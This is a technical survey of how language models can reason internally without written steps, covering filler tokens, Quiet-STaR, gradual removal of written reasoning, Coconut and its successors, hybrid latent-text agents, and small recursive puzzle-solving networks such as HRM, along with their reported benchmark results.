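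With twelve strings of three digits, the model reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before the answer. Without dots it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. With only six strings, the model could learn the task with or without dots. On a second puzzle, counting matching pairs in a disguised list, the best scores were 94% with dots, 79% without dots, and 95% with written steps.

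To check that the model used the dots to compute its answer, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number.

Learning to use the dots was difficult, however. In the successful runs, half the training examples had written steps in place of the dots, and these steps spelled out the sum for every pair. A model trained only on dots and answers stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, training on steps that depended on the results of earlier steps didn't help either. People's written reasoning usually depends on earlier steps in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they left open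 whether larger ones might.

### Filler in large models

Some larger models do benefit from filler tokens, even though no one is known to have trained them for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer maths questions without writing out any reasoning, with or without counting between the question and the answer. Counting to 300 raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised it from 47% to 59%. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well on the competition problems, and so did repeating the question several times.

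The effect varies a lot between models. Filler did not significantly improve GPT-4.1's arithmetic, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the question raised the score to 68%. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning. When allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the same competition problems.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) present good evidence that models do useful computation at filler positions, and that filler doesn't just change how they respond to the prompt. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on such questions, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. It helped only when it came after the question.

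They then paired questions that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. While the model worked on one question, they replaced its cached results at the filler positions with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both runs, so the difference must have come from what the model had computed at the dots.

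Brauer and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to intermediate-layer hidden states at the filler positions, to see which tokens the network would predict if it stopped there. When the task was to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

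When the model solved systems of equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared across its layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but they were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Each value in the equations depends on the last, but the chain is short enough for a large model to complete in a single pass.

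Models can also produce the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, did so in 71% of attempts when instructed. On those attempts, counting for 25 tokens raised its score on the equations from 29% to 46%. Counting doesn't add depth either, because the next number is the same whatever the model has worked out.

### Hidden words at every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) fills the gap between words with reasoning written in actual words. It builds on the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that trained a model on its own explanations when they led to correct answers. *Quiet-STaR* applies a similar method to ordinary text, which has no questions with answers to check, so the model instead tries to explain what comes next.

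After every token of a training text, the model samples a short rationale, or thought, usually 8 to 16 tokens long and enclosed by learned start and end markers. Generating each thought separately would be very slow, but a single forward pass already predicts the next token at every position. The software samples one token from each prediction to start a thought there. An attention mask lets each thought token attend only to the text before its thought and to earlier tokens of the same thought. Each further pass adds one token to every thought, so sixteen passes are enough to generate a sixteen-token thought at every position.

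At first the thoughts are not much use and would make predictions worse. A small network called the mixing head therefore compares the hidden states from before and after each thought and chooses a weight w between the two predictions:

log p_mixed = w · log p_before + (1 − w) · log p_after

Finally, the model learns which thoughts to produce. It samples several at each position, and the reward for a thought T is

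r(T) = log p_mixed(next few true tokens | T) − the average of this over the sampled thoughts

Suppose the true continuation has probability 0.3 after one thought and 0.1 after another. The logarithms of these probabilities are −1.20 and −2.30, and their average is −1.75. The better thought gets a reward of 0.55, the amount by which its logarithm exceeds the average, and training makes that thought more likely. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they ignored negative rewards, so the worse thought has no effect.

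Unlike pauses, these thoughts add serial depth, as written steps do. They form an ordinary chain of thought that the user doesn't see but someone with access to the model could read. In one example, the text describes how magnesium nitride forms, and the model begins to write out the reaction in its thought. This makes the next step in the text, heating the metal, easier to predict.

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, this way on mathematical web pages. They did not train it on the test tasks, but its score, measured as the probability it assigned to the correct answer, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts produced larger gains. Training on general web text instead raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. On average, the thoughts hardly improved the prediction of ordinary text, and the benefit was concentrated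 on difficult tokens.

Written steps still helped much more than silent thoughts did. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, the original Mistral reached 40.6% when it wrote out its reasoning eight times and took the most common answer. Adding silent thoughts to the written steps raised this to 47.7%.

Generation is much slower because the model writes a whole thought before each word, including words that need no thought. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that with sixteen-token thoughts, generating 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt took 53 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the original model.

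### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

Quiet-STaR's reward has lasted better than the rest of the method. Newer methods also use ordinary text to teach reasoning, but they don't require a hidden thought before every word when the model is in use.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason about what the next token will be and rewards correct predictions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) instead rewards the model for predicting the next segment of text, which depends less on exact word choice. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), the model first learns to imitate thoughts that a teacher model has added to pretraining text, then improves its thoughts through reinforcement learning.

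Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, stay closest to Quiet-STaR. Their reward for a thought c before token xₜ is

r(c) = log p(xₜ | earlier text, c) − log p̄(xₜ | earlier text)

where p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't get to think. A thought that doubles the probability of the true token earns log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers chose just one random position in each document and allowed thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. Length mattered a great deal. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average score on their maths and science tests was only 11.5%, compared with 42.2% at 2,048, and the original model scored about 34%. That is a poor sign for very short thoughts, at least in this kind of training.

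This sampling makes training require much more computation, so a fair comparison has to give both methods the same amount. The computation needed for RLP on 170 million tokens is enough for ordinary training on 6 billion. With computation matched this way, a model with 1.7 billion parameters still averaged 43.4% with RLP, against 38.0% with ordinary training.

The benefit was much smaller after the usual later training, though. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the scores were 68.1% with RLP and 65.3% without it. Much of the early gain may have come from learning to reason and answer in the way the tests require, which the later stages teach anyway.

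### Taking the written steps away

Another approach trains a model with written steps and then removes them. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher model solves problems by writing out the steps. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. A student model then uses these predicted states to produce the answer.

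Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They first train a model to write out its steps, then delete the steps gradually from the beginning, training the model further after each deletion. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the steps, the loss after s deletions is

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

and s rises until no steps are left. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model writes all numbers backwards, which makes the digits easier to predict.

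| Tokens deleted | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Removing tokens abruptly destabilizes training. To smooth the change, the software occasionally removes a few more tokens than scheduled, which gives the model some practice at the next stage.

GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. It was about as accurate as a model that writes out its steps, and eleven times as fast. The same model scored zero when it was trained only on questions and answers, and the 2023 method reached only 10% on five-digit numbers. But each of these models was trained on about 808,000 examples of a single task, and long multiplication has many parts that a network can work out in parallel.

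Word problems were harder to internalise. Mistral 7B reached 51% on GSM8K this way, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, reached 31%, compared with 28% and 74%, so it kept hardly any of the benefit of written steps. Training can also stop partway, leaving some steps written out. On eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the steps, but it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

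Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to Quiet-STaR. They shortened its thoughts from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8, then trained a model with no thoughts to match the predictions of the one that still had them. For Mistral 7B, average accuracy over four tests was 32.0% for the original model, 39.2% with full Quiet-STaR and 41.0% for the final version, which runs as fast as the original. On Qwen2.5 7B, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 57.5% with full Quiet-STaR to 54.4%, still above the original model's 48.7%. The original models had not had the extra training on mathematical text, which could account for some of the improvement.

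Recent work often replaces the deleted steps with a few silent positions. *SPOT* (2026) cuts spans out of written solutions, puts a pause token in each gap and trains the token's hidden state to stand in for the missing text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses a short series of special tokens that mean nothing to a human reader.

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) report in *LoRi* that implicit methods still often fall short of written reasoning. Their method trains a student model to match a simplified summary of the teacher's hidden states, and it comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on maths benchmarks. Coconut, a well-known method that adapts Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion of written steps, trains on the final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step.

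## How can a model use its own hidden states as thoughts?

A continuous thought feeds the hidden state the model has just computed back in as the next input, whereas a pause token feeds in the same vector every time. The next forward pass can therefore continue from where the last one finished. Each thought adds a full stack of layers to the serial depth, as a written token does, but the model doesn't have to reduce its state to a single word first.

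The best-known design of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

### How Coconut works

Coconut skips the usual step of turning the last hidden state into a token and back into a vector. After the question, the software inserts a marker that opens the latent mode. The last-layer hidden state at that marker becomes the next input vector, the hidden state computed from that vector becomes the one after, and so on. A second marker closes the latent mode, and the model goes back to writing. If the opening marker is at position i, the inputs are

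e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the usual vector for token x and h is the last hidden state at a position. The thoughts stay in the context, so later positions can attend to them just as they attend to words.

Hao and colleagues tried ending the reasoning either when a small classifier classified a thought as the stopping point or after a fixed number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number.

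### Replacing written steps

It isn't clear how to train such a model, because nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like. Hao and colleagues adapted Deng and colleagues' method of gradually deleting written steps, replacing the deleted steps with continuous thoughts. At stage k, k × c thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is a number the developers choose. Hao and colleagues set c to two for maths and one for logic puzzles.

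One of their GSM8K examples is about a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is how much he pays per year. Here is the example at three points in the curriculum:

| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
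| Stage 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| Last stage | 6 | none | 300 |

For maths, the number of thoughts stops growing at six. The last stage removes any remaining written steps, so in this example six thoughts replace four steps.

The training loss covers only the text that is left:

−log p(remaining steps, answer | question, thoughts)

This loss doesn't require the thoughts to encode the steps they replaced. At stage 1, the two vectors can hold anything that helps the model predict "2 / 0.5 = 4" and what follows. Unlike sampled words, the thoughts are ordinary vectors, so backpropagation can pass straight through them.

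The curriculum was essential. A model that began training at the last stage solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a model trained without reasoning.

### Where Coconut wins and loses

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K, on ProntoQA, which has true-or-false questions about invented categories, and on ProsQA, a harder dataset they made themselves. A ProsQA problem is a list of statements such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", followed by a question like "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Many chains of statements reach neither option, so the model has to find the one that does.

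| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same curriculum, with pause tokens as the thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same curriculum, with no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut scores almost nine points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, although it answers in about a third of the time (0.09 seconds against 0.26). It scores almost twenty points higher on ProsQA, which is the result people usually cite in its favour.

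In the last two rows, models that went through the same curriculum with pause tokens, or with nothing in place of the deleted steps, did nearly as well on ProsQA. So most of the improvement on that task came from the curriculum and very little from feeding hidden states back. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck in the two logic tasks. The feedback does seem to matter on GSM8K, where the model that used it scored ten points higher than the one with pause tokens.

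GSM8K accuracy rose as the number of thoughts per step increased from zero to one to two, but using three made the results slightly worse and more variable. The training loss spiked when training added three new thoughts at once.

The benefit also shrank in larger models. With one thought per step, Coconut raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0% without reasoning to 31.7%, but raised that of Llama 3-8B only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues think the transition to reasoning with hidden states may be harder for larger models because they have already been trained so much on language.

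### Can one thought hold several branches?

The paper's most influential claim is that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. A model that writes its reasoning has to pick one step to write down. Coconut might instead keep several options open and drop the bad ones later, much like breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a tree one level at a time.

To look for this, Hao and colleagues made the model return to writing after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name. In one problem, the statements put Alex directly in four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to "lempus", one of the four. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. If the model had committed to the most likely first step, it would have taken the wrong branch. Over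 the whole test set, the probabilities were spread out after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

The model also judged categories near the end of a chain more accurately than those further back. If early choices are hard to evaluate, it helps to put them off.

This evidence doesn't establish that the model is following up several options at once. Every hidden state in an ordinary language model also gives probabilities to several next words, and a spread of probabilities may only mean that the model is unsure. Later theoretical work shows that a transformer can search a graph in this way, but leaves open whether trained models do. Pause tokens also work about as well as continuous thoughts on ProsQA, so the task evidently doesn't require searching in continuous thoughts.

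### Other vectors to feed back

Coconut's main successors differ in what they feed back and how the model learns to use it. Some also produce different thoughts each time they run, which is important for reinforcement learning.

| Design | What goes back in | Training | Do thoughts vary between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | last hidden state | predict the remaining text as written steps disappear | no |
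| CODI | last hidden state | match the hidden states of a teacher that writes its steps | no |
| Soft Thinking | weighted mixture of token vectors | none | no |
| PonderLM | weighted mixture of token vectors | next-token pretraining | no |
| LaDiR | vectors refined from random noise | reproduce compressed versions of written reasoning | yes |
| NF-CoT | vectors sampled one after another | the same, followed by reinforcement learning | yes |

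Like Coconut, CODI feeds a model's hidden states back to it as thoughts, but it gives those thoughts more guidance during training. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a student to give the correct answer and to bring its hidden states at certain steps close to those of a teacher that reasons in text. This is called self-distillation because the student and teacher are versions of the same model. Coconut has no target for its hidden states, so its loss affects the thoughts only through the text that follows them.

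Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, object to feeding hidden states back in as inputs. Models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters usually use the same table of token vectors for input and output, so their final hidden states look fairly similar to input token vectors. Larger models usually have separate tables, so their final hidden states look nothing like the inputs the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues argue that even extensive retraining doesn't fix this well.

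Soft Thinking uses the model's own predictions to make a more familiar vector. If p(k) is the probability of token k and e(k) is its vector, the next input is

Σₖ p(k) e(k)

Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4. Ordinary sampling would choose one of them, while Soft Thinking feeds in 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". In practice, it keeps only the most likely tokens. When the most likely token is the one that ends the reasoning, the model starts writing its answer in the normal way.

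This requires no training, but the model has rarely if ever been trained on such blends, and long runs can collapse into repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a halting rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning after enough confident (low-entropy) predictions in a row.

The mathematical argument for Soft Thinking starts from the fact that the exact probability of an answer is an average over every possible chain of thought. For the first token t alone, this is

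p(answer) = Σₜ p(t) · p(answer | t)

At each step, Soft Thinking runs the network once on the averaged input to approximate the average output of many runs. This would be exact if the network's output changed linearly with its input. It doesn't, so the accuracy of the approximation has to be measured by experiment.

On QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, Soft Thinking raised average accuracy over four maths and science benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3% and made the output 12% shorter. Part of the accuracy gain comes from removing randomness, since choosing the most likely token at each step gave 84.7%. On AIME 2024, that simpler method scored 80.0% and Soft Thinking scored 83.3%, a difference of one question in thirty.

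*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) disputes the idea that these mixtures let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Its tests suggest that the model mostly follows the most likely token in the mixture, as it would if it had received only that token.

PonderLM introduces the mixtures during pretraining. Before predicting each word, the model forms a mixture from its provisional prediction and runs the network again with this mixture as part of the input. It works much like a looped transformer, except that it turns its state into a mixture over the vocabulary between loops. PonderLM learns from ordinary text, so it needs no examples of written reasoning. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) adds a gate that lets each token stop after fewer rounds, which reduces computation in use by about 10% while keeping performance close to the original.

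### Two problems in training

Continuous thoughts must be computed one at a time during training as well as in use, which rules out the parallel training that ordinary text allows. Each thought in Coconut is computed from the one before it and isn't known in advance, so training with n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes. This is manageable with six thoughts but would be extremely slow with the thousands of steps that reasoning models now write.

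One solution is to prepare substitutes for the missing states. Tirosh and colleagues pair each word of the training text with a vector computed beforehand from another model's predictions. The network learns to predict the next vector as well as the next word. Because the vectors already exist, all positions can train at once.

The sequential problem returns in reinforcement learning. Even after the model has finished an answer, training needs the probability of each word in it, and Wang and colleagues point out that their full-bandwidth transformer must process the answer one position at a time to compute these probabilities. They suggest approximating this computation with a few parallel passes.

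The other difficulty is that reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO compare different attempts at the same question, while Coconut computes its thoughts by a fixed rule. Eight attempts at a question all contain the same six thoughts, and only the text afterwards can differ. These methods therefore have no better or worse thoughts to compare, and no probability to raise, because a fixed rule produces its one result with certainty.

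Mixtures of token vectors can avoid this problem. If the software adds random noise to the token scores before it forms each mixture, every run produces different thoughts, with probabilities that training can adjust. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) does this with Gumbel noise, which mimics the randomness of ordinary sampling. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) notes that recent work on reinforcement learning has abandoned hidden-state feedback because mixtures are more convenient, but its own experiments successfully train a Coconut-type model with reinforcement learning.

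### Learning a distribution over thoughts

LaDiR and NF-CoT make the thoughts themselves random. Both begin with an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a written chain of thought into a few vectors and another reconstructs the text from them. A second model then learns to produce suitable vectors from the question alone, using the compressed ones as training targets.

LaDiR (2025) produces thoughts by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with random vectors and removes the noise over about 30 rounds. Different starting vectors lead to different lines of thought. However, the procedure is slow and doesn't provide an exact probability for the thoughts it produces.

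Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) developed NF-CoT to get that probability, and describe it in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*. Their model generates thoughts from left to right, like words. At each position, an extra output layer predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in the next thought, and the software draws the thought from that distribution:

uᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ · ε, where ε is standard normal noise

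The means and spreads depend on the question and all the earlier thoughts, so the probability of a whole series of thoughts is a product over positions, just as it is for text:

p(u₁, …, uₙ | question) = ∏ᵢ N(uᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

The autoencoder's vectors compress text well but are hard to predict one after another. The normalizing flow is a reversible transformation that turns them into vectors that are easier to predict. Because it is reversible, it loses no information, and a standard correction term converts probabilities between the two sets of vectors. The model needs the flow only during training.

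Tu and colleagues tested NF-CoT on programming, using 64 thoughts to represent written reasoning that averaged 385 tokens. NF-CoT raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score across five benchmarks from 55.8% to 68.8%, compared with 61.6% for LaDiR. On HumanEval, one of the five, it took about half as long as LaDiR. Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing unit tests raised the average to 70.1% and kept the solutions varied. When the researchers drew many attempts per problem, the model still found more correct solutions than it had before reinforcement learning, an advantage that is often lost with ordinary GRPO on text.

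In one test on HumanEval, Tu and colleagues added so much noise to the thoughts that almost no resemblance to the originals remained (the cosine similarity fell from 1 to 0.12). The share of correct programs dropped only from 86.0% to 83.6%, though the code often changed. They conclude that the thoughts influence which solution the model writes but not whether it succeeds. If so, the model may do most of the problem-solving while it writes the program.

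In a smaller replication, *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with NF-CoT and found no accuracy advantage. It averaged about 62% on four programming benchmarks, slightly below the 62.7% from fine-tuning on answers alone. Their alternative, LLoCoT, updates all 64 thoughts together in two rounds, which avoids most of the sequential work. It averaged 63.6%, about the same as fine-tuning with written steps (63.2%), but began its answer roughly 36 times sooner.

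### Recycler

Two systems from October 2026 take hidden-state feedback in different directions. *Recycler* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, uses it at every step and doesn't have a separate latent mode. The model samples a word as usual, and a small adapter combines the word's vector with the previous position's hidden state to form the next input:

next input = adapter(e(sampled word), previous hidden state)

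The idea came from multi-token prediction heads, small add-ons that let a language model predict several words ahead. The recurrent kind receives the last word and a hidden state. ByteDance found that such a head, with only about 2% of the main model's parameters, predicted text about as well as a separate model a quarter of the main model's size. The head could do this only because the main model had already done most of the computation and passed on the result in the hidden state, which is the argument for Recycler.

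ByteDance calls the design "cost-free" because the adapter adds almost no time to text generation. Recycler takes no extra steps, so any benefit must come from better use of the computation the model already does. It also avoids the sampling problem in reinforcement learning, because the model still samples a word at every step and each word has a probability.

The developers used Recycler in pretraining, fine-tuning, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. They report that models with it outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters, most clearly in reasoning and maths. The gains were larger when the adapter was added early, but adding it later still helped, so a developer could convert an existing model without starting again. However, the comparison is by parameter count, and a smaller model that needs sequential or repeated passes in training may not be cheaper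 to produce.

*T2MLR*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, uses a similar design, but sends the previous token's state from a deeper layer to an earlier one within the middle of the network, rather than from the top to the bottom. A gate controls how much of the state gets through. The model outperformed ordinary transformers of the same size in both language pretraining and multi-step reasoning.

### Agents that think in vectors and act in text

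An AI agent searches the web, runs code and reads the results, and its tools take text as input. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to do some of their thinking in continuous thoughts. The converted models write tool calls, key decisions and the final answer as text.

The model enters latent mode by writing a marker. From then on, a small network called HybridLink adjusts each last hidden state h before feeding it back:

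R(h) = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Because the formula starts with h, the network only has to learn a correction to it. With this adapter, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored 88.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% when it trained with unmodified hidden states as inputs. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' point about mismatched vectors and shows that a modest adapter can correct most of the mismatch.

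Latent mode ends when R(h) is closer to the vector for a closing marker than to any other token's vector. Each latent stretch lasts between 16 and 256 steps. The agent keeps its cache when it calls a tool, because its thoughts exist only as vectors, which the software couldn't rebuild from the text.

**Supervised training.** Zou and colleagues began with 54,000 examples of agents solving problems in text. Other language models, guided partly by the base model's confidence, marked routine steps to be made latent and left tool calls and important decisions in words. The agent first learned to write the markers, and HybridLink learned to turn each hidden state into a vector close to that of the next word in the original text.

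At that point the model had been trained only on the vectors of real words, but in use it would receive its own imperfect versions. A final round of training addressed this in two passes. The first pass used the real words and recorded what HybridLink produced at every latent position. The second used those outputs as inputs and trained both parts together. This only approximates running the thoughts in order, but it takes two passes however many thoughts there are. On MATH-500, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 73.8% to 84.2%, about level with the 83.8% from ordinary text fine-tuning.

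The agent then trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 12,000 reasoning problems and 1,000 search tasks. It received rewards for correct answers, a small bonus for using tools, and penalties for bad formatting. Its latent steps are deterministic, so GRPO has nothing to sample there, and Zou and colleagues apply it only to the written tokens. Each latent step has probability one given everything before it, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of its written tokens' probabilities.

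During each update, HybridLink stays frozen and the software replays the recorded thoughts as fixed inputs. The reward can therefore be used to teach the agent when to enter latent mode and how to use its thoughts, but unlike NF-CoT's reward, it can't be used to compare sets of thoughts directly. The agent moved more of its reasoning into latent mode as training went on, even though the reward had no term for using that mode.

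Zou and colleagues used eleven benchmarks. The table includes seven of them, for models with 8 billion parameters. The text agent is the better of two text agents that they trained with reinforcement learning on the same data.

| Benchmark | Hybrid agent | Text agent | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.6 | 82.8 | 51.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 48.0 | 46.5 | 26.8 |
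| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 32.0 | 28.5 | 14.0 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 43.7 | 38.8 | 3.9 |
| WebWalker (exploring websites) | 42.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.4 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

The hybrid and text agents are roughly equal on maths, where they differ by about two points and the reported uncertainty is nearly four. The advantage is clearer on tasks that need a lot of searching. Coconut does very badly throughout, which fits the small gains Hao and colleagues saw on larger models, although it was never designed to call tools.

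The hybrid agents were 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the text agents. A latent step still takes a full pass through the network, so the speedup comes mainly from taking fewer steps. The total number of words and thoughts fell by about 35% at 4 billion parameters and by just over half at the two larger sizes.

Zou and colleagues estimate that the cost of answering a million questions drops from $359 to $98 with the smallest model and from $470 to $176 with the largest. They calculated this from the number of operations and an assumed price for computing time. The estimate excludes the cost of processing the prompt, attending to a long context and running the tools, which could make up much of the total for an agent that spends its time searching.

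It is less clear why the agents need fewer steps. In supervised training, each thought stands for one word of the original text, so unlike NF-CoT's thoughts, it doesn't condense several words. The thoughts also stay very close to words. When Zou and colleagues replaced every thought with the vector of its nearest token, the larger model's score on MATH-500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%. At least on that benchmark, the agent's latent reasoning is close to an ordinary chain of thought that it doesn't print.

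## Why do small recursive networks solve hard puzzles?

Some of the most striking results for internal reasoning come from networks that don't use language. They have only a few million parameters and learn to solve grid puzzles such as Sudoku from about a thousand examples. Each network takes in a whole grid, revises its hidden states many times, and predicts every cell of the answer at once.

The first to attract wide attention was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tested it on three kinds of puzzle:

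- Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard Sudokus. A fast conventional solver has to guess and backtrack about 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on a recent handmade set.
- Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, and that path is always more than 110 steps long.
- ARC-AGI shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version.

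### Two modules at two speeds

HRM keeps two hidden states, each with a vector for every cell of the grid. A fast module L updates one of them and a slow module H updates the other. Each module is a four-layer transformer. If x is the puzzle in vector form, the updates are

z_L ← L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← H(z_L + z_H)

The fast module (L) runs twice, then the slow module (H) runs once, and the sequence repeats. An output layer reads the answer from the slow module's state, z_H, alone. Wang and colleagues chose two speeds because a simple loop tends to settle quickly, after which more passes change nothing. Each update of z_H gives the fast module a new context, so its state starts changing again.

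These six updates make up one segment, which is 24 layers deep. HRM runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the previous one's final states, for a total of up to 384 layers.

To save memory, HRM sends the training signal only through the last L update and the last H update of each segment. As with Attractor Models, the justification assumes that the loop settles on a final state. If z* is the final slow state and F is one more pass, the exact gradient of z* with respect to the weights θ is

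∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. The inverse equals I + J + J² + …, and HRM keeps only the first term, I. This one-step gradient is a good approximation when J is small and the loop really has settled.

HRM also uses deep supervision. After every segment, the training software compares the current answer with the correct one, updates the weights, and passes the states to the next segment as constants. This trains the network to improve a half-finished solution.

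An extra output layer learns when to stop by estimating one value for halting and another for continuing. Halting earns a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns no immediate reward, and its target is the larger of the two values after the next segment. Training moves on to a new puzzle when the halting value is higher, though some runs are randomly forced to go longer. On Sudoku-Extreme, training moved on after fewer than two segments on average. During testing, HRM runs all 16 segments.

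With 1,000 training examples for each task, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved no puzzles in either set. On ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary transformer and 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time. The paper's abstract calls the Sudoku and maze results nearly perfect, but the near-perfect Sudoku result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

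That larger set does provide some evidence that depth matters. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer improved its accuracy on these Sudokus up to a point, but making it wider didn't.

### Where HRM's ARC score came from

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on tasks that aren't public. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for such a small network, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time to find out what was responsible for the first result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the hierarchy contributed little. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters came within about five points of HRM when it replaced the two modules and the rest of the method stayed the same. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

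Repeated refinement mattered much more. Accuracy rose by 13 points when going from one segment to two, and doubled when going from one to eight. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. This resembles Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's result for Attractor Models, where the loop mostly helped to train a better single pass.

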